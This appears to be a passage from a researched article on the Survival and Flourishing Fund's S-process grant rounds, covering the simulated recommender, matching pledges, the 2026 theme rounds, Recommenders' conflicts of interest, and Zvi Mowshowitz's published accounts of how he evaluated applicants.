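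MIRI's results also changed sharply from one year to the next. In 2024 it received only $54,000, all from the Freedom Track. After that round, SFF used the Recommenders' curves to calculate how they would have spent another $5 million or $10 million. It published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), which lists any organisation that would have gained at least $100,000 or a tenth of its request. MIRI's own application isn't on the list, even with the extra $10 million. Yet a year later, with at least two of the same three people on the Freedom panel, MIRI received the third-largest recommendation of the round. A larger Freedom budget cannot fully explain the increase. MIRI submitted a new application with different needs, and it accepted most of the money in a conditional form that improved its score, as described below.

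The Synthetic Mean Recommender favoured different organisations. In 2025, FAR AI received $676,000 from it and only $243,000 from the three tracks combined. The Synthetic Mean Recommender also recommended $402,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had modest support from every track. In 2024, three organisations (The Future Society, Pour Demain and Columbia University's History Lab) received money only from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so they would have received nothing under turn-taking alone. Real panel members must have seen some value in them, because the average came from the members' own curves, but each member had a better use for their own budget.

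The simulated Recommender controlled about 9 per cent of the money in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025. That is enough to fund a few widely liked projects that would otherwise have missed out, but funding still depended mostly on the enthusiasm of individual Recommenders.

### Matching Pledges

In 2025, SFF began making part of its recommendations as Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money from others. Each applicant chooses a deadline and a matching rate, under which Tallinn adds between $0.25 and $4 for each outside dollar.

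The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, received a pledge of $696,000 at a rate of 0.25, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. It receives 25 cents for every dollar it raises from others, so it must raise $2,784,000 to claim the full amount. At MIRI's rate of 1, it would need to raise only $696,000.

Applicants have a reason to accept such terms, because the algorithm counts the outside money as part of what a pledge achieves and so values the application more highly than an unconditional grant. A low rate should bring a larger boost, since each of Tallinn's dollars then comes with more outside money, but the organisation risks missing its target. Together, the 29 organisations would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim their pledges in full, and four that chose the lowest rate account for $9.1 million of that.

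SFF hopes the pledges will make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn and encourage other donors. Their success depends on whether those donors would have given anyway. If a regular supporter simply times a donation to fall before the deadline, the donation raises the organisation's score even though the pledge did not attract it.

The pledges also make the 2025 totals less certain than those of earlier years. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was conditional, including everything MIRI could receive beyond the $215,000 it already had in Speculation Grants. The $994,000 pledged to PIBBSS was also conditional. Some of the Freedom Track's unexpectedly large total may therefore never be paid.

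### The rounds of 2026

For 2026, SFF kept the three tracks and added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. SFF estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the other two tracks and each theme, so half of the expected money was meant for specialised panels.

SFF had tried something similar in 2024, when a separate S-process round distributed $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features built into AI chips that could enforce limits on their use. The 2026 themes took it much further from its usual work. SFF presents them as a way to reach organisations that earlier rounds had rarely supported, though it connects each theme to AI. It argues that how people treat animals today may influence the values they build into AI systems, and that enhancing human intelligence could help people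 keep pace with machines. On climate, it concedes that AI's present effect on the environment is tiny, but expects AI could both speed up clean energy and increase demand for power.

The theme rounds had stricter boundaries than the tracks. Each theme round had its own Recommenders with relevant expertise, who saw only applications submitted or redirected to that theme. An animal welfare panel therefore could not spend its budget on AI safety research in general, although the Freedom panel had been able to.

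Because these subjects lay outside its network, SFF asked LessWrong readers to suggest Recommenders. For the self-enhancement round, it wanted people who knew about stem cells, brain-computer interfaces, or preserving and scanning brains. It also sought people for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks with experience in fields including legal and political work against concentrated power.

SFF planned to announce the Main Round's results in September 2026 and the theme rounds' results by the end of November. By early December, neither the results nor an official list of Recommenders had been found. Alexander is the one Recommender known by name. In April, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate applications for the round with the 22 April deadline, which was the Main Round. The panelist who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* also served in that round.

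### Conflicts of interest

Recommenders in every period have had ties to organisations that their own round supported. SFF's announcements of results do not include a recusal rule, and the procedure described earlier comes from a participant's account of the second round of 2021. SFF states that Recommenders may invite organisations to apply.

The published tables for the early rounds give no breakdown by Recommender, so outsiders can see that a Recommender had a tie to a grantee but not who supplied the money. The first panel recommended $200,000 for CFAR, which Critch had co-founded. Habryka was running LessWrong when he sat on the first panel of 2021, which recommended $1,055,000 for it. He also sat on the next panel, which made its largest recommendation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which he helped to manage. If the panels followed the recusal procedure, other members must have supplied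 this money.

Since 2024, the breakdown by track has shown the most that some recommenders could have directed to organizations they led or had led. Two of MIRI's leaders sat on the panel in the year it received $1,607,000, but they belonged to the Main Track, which contributed only $46,000. Even without any recusal, they could not have directed more than $46,000 to MIRI from their own budgets. Turan had previously led the AI Objectives Institute, for which SFF recommended $538,000 in 2024, but none of it came from the Main Track, on which he served.

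Balsa is harder to judge. Mowshowitz founded this small policy organisation, which campaigns to reform American shipping law. In 2024 it received $33,000, all from the Freedom Track, on which he sat. The sum was significant for Balsa. In a fundraising letter reproduced in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the organisation says its income in a typical year is about $100,000. The table cannot show whether Mowshowitz stood aside. If he did, the recommendation came from Watson or the anonymous third member, unless Tallinn adjusted it.

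Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the S-process software, according to Lightcone Commons, its platform for donors and evaluators. SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, almost all from the Main Track. Helping to develop the software seems a weaker conflict of interest than having a seat on the panel, since the software only processes the preferences that Recommenders and the Funder enter.

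The usual defence of such ties is that the people best able to judge a specialised field work in it. An outsider who cannot tell whether a research agenda is promising has to rely on the applicant's account or ask an insider, whose undeclared interests then influence the grant. Good evaluators are also scarce, and Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* includes the argument that philanthropic foundations rarely attract the best ones. An S-process panel can at least use an expert's knowledge of a hundred other applicants while preventing that person's budget from going to their employer.

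This is a good reason to appoint insiders, but recusal handles only the most obvious conflicts. It does little about friendships or people's natural preference for work like their own. Applicants can also become recommenders. Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme at Cambridge received a recommendation of $280,000 in 2024, and he was evaluating other applicants a year later. Someone in that position may hesitate to criticise an organisation whose staff could sit on the next panel, and a vote on declared ties would not reveal that hesitation.

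SFF could answer many of the questions about individual grants by publishing which Recommenders recused themselves from each decision. This would do little harm to Recommenders who have agreed to be named, but it would endanger the anonymity SFF promised the others, because a recusal from the application of an organisation with three employees would nearly identify the Recommender.

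## What Recommenders wrote about their choices

Most public information about how Recommenders choose comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who served as a Recommender in 2021-H2, 2024 and 2025 and wrote about all three rounds.

In a December 2021 essay, he described his first round, which allocated $9.6 million. Besides attending the panel's four meetings, he talked to colleagues individually, met several applicants, and spent many hours reading and doing research. This felt to him like a lot of time, but far less than a decision about that much money deserved.

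He wrote as a critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. SFF has no formal connection to EA, but he thought EA's reputations, relationships and ways of thinking had largely captured the round. By his count, which included Lightcone, more than half the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding. One colleague shared many of his concerns, but the rest mostly did not. He still praised the whole panel for taking the job seriously and for cooperating instead of acting strategically. Three of the six members are anonymous, so outsiders have only his account of how they thought.

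### How he judged applicants in 2021

According to Mowshowitz, Recommenders judged an ordinary application by asking whether they cared about the cause, whether the plan would achieve anything, and whether they could trust the applicant to carry it out. They also considered whether the project might backfire and whether supporting it would make them uncomfortable. An application that satisfied them on all these points usually got money, because the panel had more money than good places to put it. He believed that any single Recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Enthusiasm raised the amount an applicant received but often wasn't necessary for getting funded.

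He could not fund Lightcone because he wrote regularly on LessWrong and had close friends on the team. He explained at length why he liked its plan to offer office space, meals and practical help to people working on AI safety. He argued that small errands and expenses take up a surprising share of these people's time. He added that he was one of the people whose lives the plan would improve, and concluded that he had been right to stand aside.

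He also invited an application from Emergent Ventures India, which makes small grants to talented individuals, and funded it. He went back and forth with the food charity ALLFED several times before deciding to support it. One complaint was that, as he understood it, ALLFED had estimated the yearly probability of nuclear war by averaging a range of survey answers and had not lowered the estimate as peaceful years went by.

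The objection can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a yearly risk of 5 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, for an average of 2.55 per cent. Fifty years without a war are much less likely if the higher figure is right, so taking those years into account lowers the estimate to about 0.5 per cent.

ALLFED replied in the EA Forum comments that it had used a different method, a fault tree, which breaks an accidental war down into the events that would have to happen for it to start. For events that had never occurred, ALLFED had already lowered the probability based on how many times they could have occurred, so lowering it further would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED added that the analysis covered only a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia against the other, and left out deliberate attacks and any war involving China.

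The exchange led Mowshowitz to add a postscript to his essay and ALLFED to lower its estimate to reflect the years since its data ended. ALLFED reported that its food research still compared well with AI safety work under the revised model. This is a good example of what a Recommender can find by looking closely, but few applicants in any round have received that much attention.

### What the process rewarded

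Mowshowitz listed ten things an applicant should do to get as much money as possible, and stressed that he did not want organisations to behave this way. He published the list because insiders would otherwise understand the incentives better than outsiders.

His advice to ask for a lot follows from the straight-line curve that the software used by default. Suppose, as before, that the first dollar is worth v and money is useless beyond m dollars, while the best alternative use of a dollar is worth c. If nobody else funds the applicant, the Recommender keeps giving until the next dollar is worth only c. The grant is then

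x = m(1 − c/v).

If v is twice c, the applicant gets half of m, which is $100,000 for an organisation that could use $200,000 and $500,000 for one that has persuaded the Recommender it could use $1 million. Persuading the Recommender that the work is twice as good helps less, because it raises the grant only from 50 to 75 per cent of m.

The same formula supports his claim that quality above a certain threshold made little difference in 2021. When money is plentiful, c is low. If c is a tenth of v, the applicant gets 90 per cent of m, and doubling v raises that only to 95 per cent. If money is so scarce that c is nine tenths of v, doubling v raises the grant from 10 to 55 per cent of m.

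The same default hurt applicants who asked for modest amounts. An organisation that needed exactly $200,000 and said so would probably get less, because the curve assigned almost no value to its last dollars. If it offered some story about what it would do with $400,000, Recommenders could more easily give it the $200,000. They could also change the curve's shape to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought the corrections fell well short.

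Organisations that asked for a large grant needed a credible plan for spending it, and he worried that this pushed them to grow beyond what they could do well. A charity that saved its grant might find it harder to raise money later, while one that spent everything could cite its larger budget when asking for more. The panel told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend their money soon.

Mowshowitz also advised applicants to be "legible", meaning that a stranger can easily recognise what they do and why it might help. A busy Recommender can quickly understand a plan to write papers on AI policy. An unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain, and even a vague doubt about the applicant's competence could seriously damage an application. Fitting into an existing cause also helped, because it made the work easier to recognise. He noticed that the activities that counted as legible tended to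 increase EA's influence or send money to EA's own projects.

Applicants also benefited from knowing Recommenders. A Recommender who trusted someone on the team could skip much of the checking, but one whose tie to the team counted as a conflict of interest could not support the application.

All of this is one participant's model of one round. SFF publishes the recommendations but not the rejected applications, so outsiders cannot test whether applicants who asked for less or knew fewer people did worse.

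### Good applicants and too little time in 2024

Three years later, Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, reported more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality. He partly credited Speculation Grants, which had filtered out weaker applicants. The shortage was now of money rather than applicants, and he knew he would run out before he had funded everything in his top category, which he called "shut up and take my money".

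He had well over 100 applications to evaluate and about as much time as in 2021. He read most of them once, looked at a few of the linked documents and moved on unless something quickly stood out. This was still more reading than the 2026 panelist did. For more promising applicants, he wrote to people who might know them or arranged a call, usually of 30 to 60 minutes. AI was of limited help.

Mowshowitz also scored the applications he did not intend to fund, because the Synthetic Mean Recommender used everyone's scores. Some of the money therefore depended on hurried judgments by him and perhaps others.

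He felt most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as an achievement he could verify or a person he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favoured insiders, tried to correct for it, and doubted he had done enough. He had warned outsiders about this advantage in 2021, and his own method now added to it. He probably relied on people he knew because he lacked the time to investigate for himself.

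Many applicants now did as Mowshowitz had advised in 2021, asking for far more than they had ever spent and telling polished stories that linked them to credible people. He went through the list again to check whether each request was reasonable for the organisation's size, and tried to reward modest ones.

SFF had meanwhile changed the software in a way that addressed part of his criticism. Recommenders could now describe an applicant's needs with several linear equations, instead of a single curve fixed by three settings. They could give the first $100,000 a very high value and everything after it little or none, even if the applicant had asked for $500,000. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on average, but less than before, and he knew it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

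### What freedom meant in practice

Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in 2024, and his account helps explain why that track often funded ordinary AI safety work. At the first session, he asked how much weight to give freedom and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case based on freedom, so he considered every application, ranked the explicitly freedom-focused ones higher than he otherwise would have, and still gave money to whatever seemed best overall.

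He also found the idea hard to apply. People need to be alive to be free, but SFF's other Recommenders were already focusing on survival. A light rule now might prevent a much harsher one later, and more freedom for bad actors could mean less for everyone else. He named Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid vaccines, as the most pro-freedom policy of the previous five years.

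The separate tracks also made it difficult to divide up the long list of applications, because he could compare notes with only two other Recommenders.

### The guides for donors

After the 2024 round, Mowshowitz turned what he had learned into a guide for other donors. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) sorts organisations by cause and rates his confidence in each as high, medium or low. It also estimates whether each could use less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) keeps this system, covers his findings from both rounds, and adds some organisations that had not applied to either.

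Even a low rating in his 2024 guide is a recommendation, because he left most SFF applicants out. He omitted organisations when he thought his full opinion would not help them, and removed any that asked, so readers cannot treat an absence as criticism. He repeatedly warned that he had lacked the time to investigate properly, and that a low rating often reflected this more than any fault he had found.

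In the 2024 guide, Mowshowitz considered the AI Futures Project the strongest case among applicants with which he had no conflict of interest. It produces forecasts about AI and is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a Recommender in 2023-H1, who had left OpenAI at great financial cost to keep his right to speak about the company. In 2025, Mowshowitz named Lightcone as his first choice across all categories. He disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent organisation, and had known the team for years. He also listed Balsa and his own blog, both with high confidence, under a heading that made the conflict of interest obvious.

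Several of Mowshowitz's favourites had leaders who had served as Recommenders, including Habryka at Lightcone, Barnes at METR and Bourgon at MIRI. This may be because SFF chooses Recommenders from among the people who run good organisations. But Mowshowitz also knew far more about these people than about most applicants, and he had written that personal knowledge gave him confidence.

His views had changed in several ways since 2021:

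- **Urgency.** He had once been comfortable with saving money for later rounds. By 2024 he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon and that donors should spend much more aggressively.
- **Training programmes.** He had sought out Emergent Ventures India in 2021, but now doubted that AI safety needed more programmes to attract newcomers, since existing organisations could not fund all the good people they had.
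- **Regranting.** He refused to give SFF money to funds that would pass it on, because he could give directly to good projects. He still considered such funds reasonable for small donors with little time, and his first choice among them in 2024 was SFF itself.
- **Slow research.** He still valued mathematical work that might take many years to pay off, but gave it less priority than before.

The 2025 guide also explains why donors might want something like the S-process. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created SFF largely so he could truthfully tell people that his donations were out of his hands. Otherwise he would have had to wonder whether everyone he met was trying to raise money. The rules only partly fit this explanation, since Tallinn makes the final decision on the amounts.

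### His ratings and the Freedom Track's money

The Freedom Track's published recommendations allow a rough comparison with his ratings. Mowshowitz was only one of the track's three members in both years.

| Organisation | Confidence in 2024 | Confidence in 2025 | Freedom Track, 2024 | Freedom Track, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | High | High | $352,000 | $361,000 |
| MIRI | High | High | $54,000 | $1,561,000 |
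| AI Policy Institute | High | High | $142,000 | $584,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | High | High | $145,000 | $356,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Medium | High | $113,000 | $538,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | High | High | $28,000 | $26,000 |
| SaferAI | High | Low | $0 | $307,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Medium | Low | $8,000 | $38,000 |

Mowshowitz's ratings in the 2025 guide broadly agree with the Freedom Track's recommendations. In the parts on AI policy, public education and pausing AI, he gave his highest rating to 14 organisations that also appear in that year's results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Freedom Track recommendations totalling about $6.0 million for these organisations, or 43 per cent of the track's total. The organisations he rated low in those parts received less than $0.5 million from the track.

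Some of the exceptions have simple explanations. Lightcone was his favourite, but it received little from the track because a conflict of interest prevented him from funding it. SaferAI lost its high rating partly because its leader left after the round had ended. In 2024 he deliberately gave little to organisations that he expected to find money elsewhere, and he named METR and MIRI as examples. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists only $2,000 for METR from the Freedom Track that year. That expectation also partly explains MIRI's small recommendation. He was confident that MIRI deserved support, but its needs exceeded his whole budget.

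Other recommendations fit Mowshowitz's stated priorities poorly. The track's second-largest recommendation in 2025 was $1,002,000 for PIBBSS. He had given PIBBSS a low rating a year earlier, asking whether the field needed more programmes of this kind, and in 2025 he again gave low priority to developing talent. The recommendation may have come from one of the other two members, or he may have made an exception. The largest Freedom recommendation of 2024, $353,000, went to Global Shield, which the guide's section on AI policy doesn't mention.

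In a few cases, he said directly that he had helped fund a project. He wrote about Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on AI and psychological manipulation, that he was "excited to help this get funded". It received $38,000, all from the Freedom Track. The guide names its leader as "Neil Watson", apparently a misspelling of Nell Watson, his colleague on the track. If so, the usual rule would have prevented her from funding the project, and his remark shows that he was someone who could.

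He also admitted that he gave the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, less in 2025 than he later wished, because he misjudged how to adjust his curves for the new matching pledges. The published amounts are therefore an imperfect record even of what a Recommender wanted. The guides contain his ratings but not the curves he entered, so they don't show how much of the track's money he directed.

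### The other Recommenders

No other named Recommender is known to have published a comparable account. Habryka has defended the design of the process, and Alexander announced in 2026 that he would help evaluate applications, but neither statement explains particular choices. Ben Hoskin, Olle Häggström, Kokotajlo, Benjamin Todd, Nathan Labenz and Watson are not known to have published any account of how they chose. The anonymous panelist who criticised the 2026 round wrote mainly about the process.

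Mowshowitz wrote that other Recommenders in 2024 paid close attention to salaries and worried that they might be too high. He thought low pay was the bigger danger, since people working on AI safety could earn far more at AI companies. He also wrote that a Recommender with a background in technical standards was impressed by the AI Standards Lab, and that another thought well of PIBBSS's approach. He did not name either of them, and they may have understood their own reasons differently.
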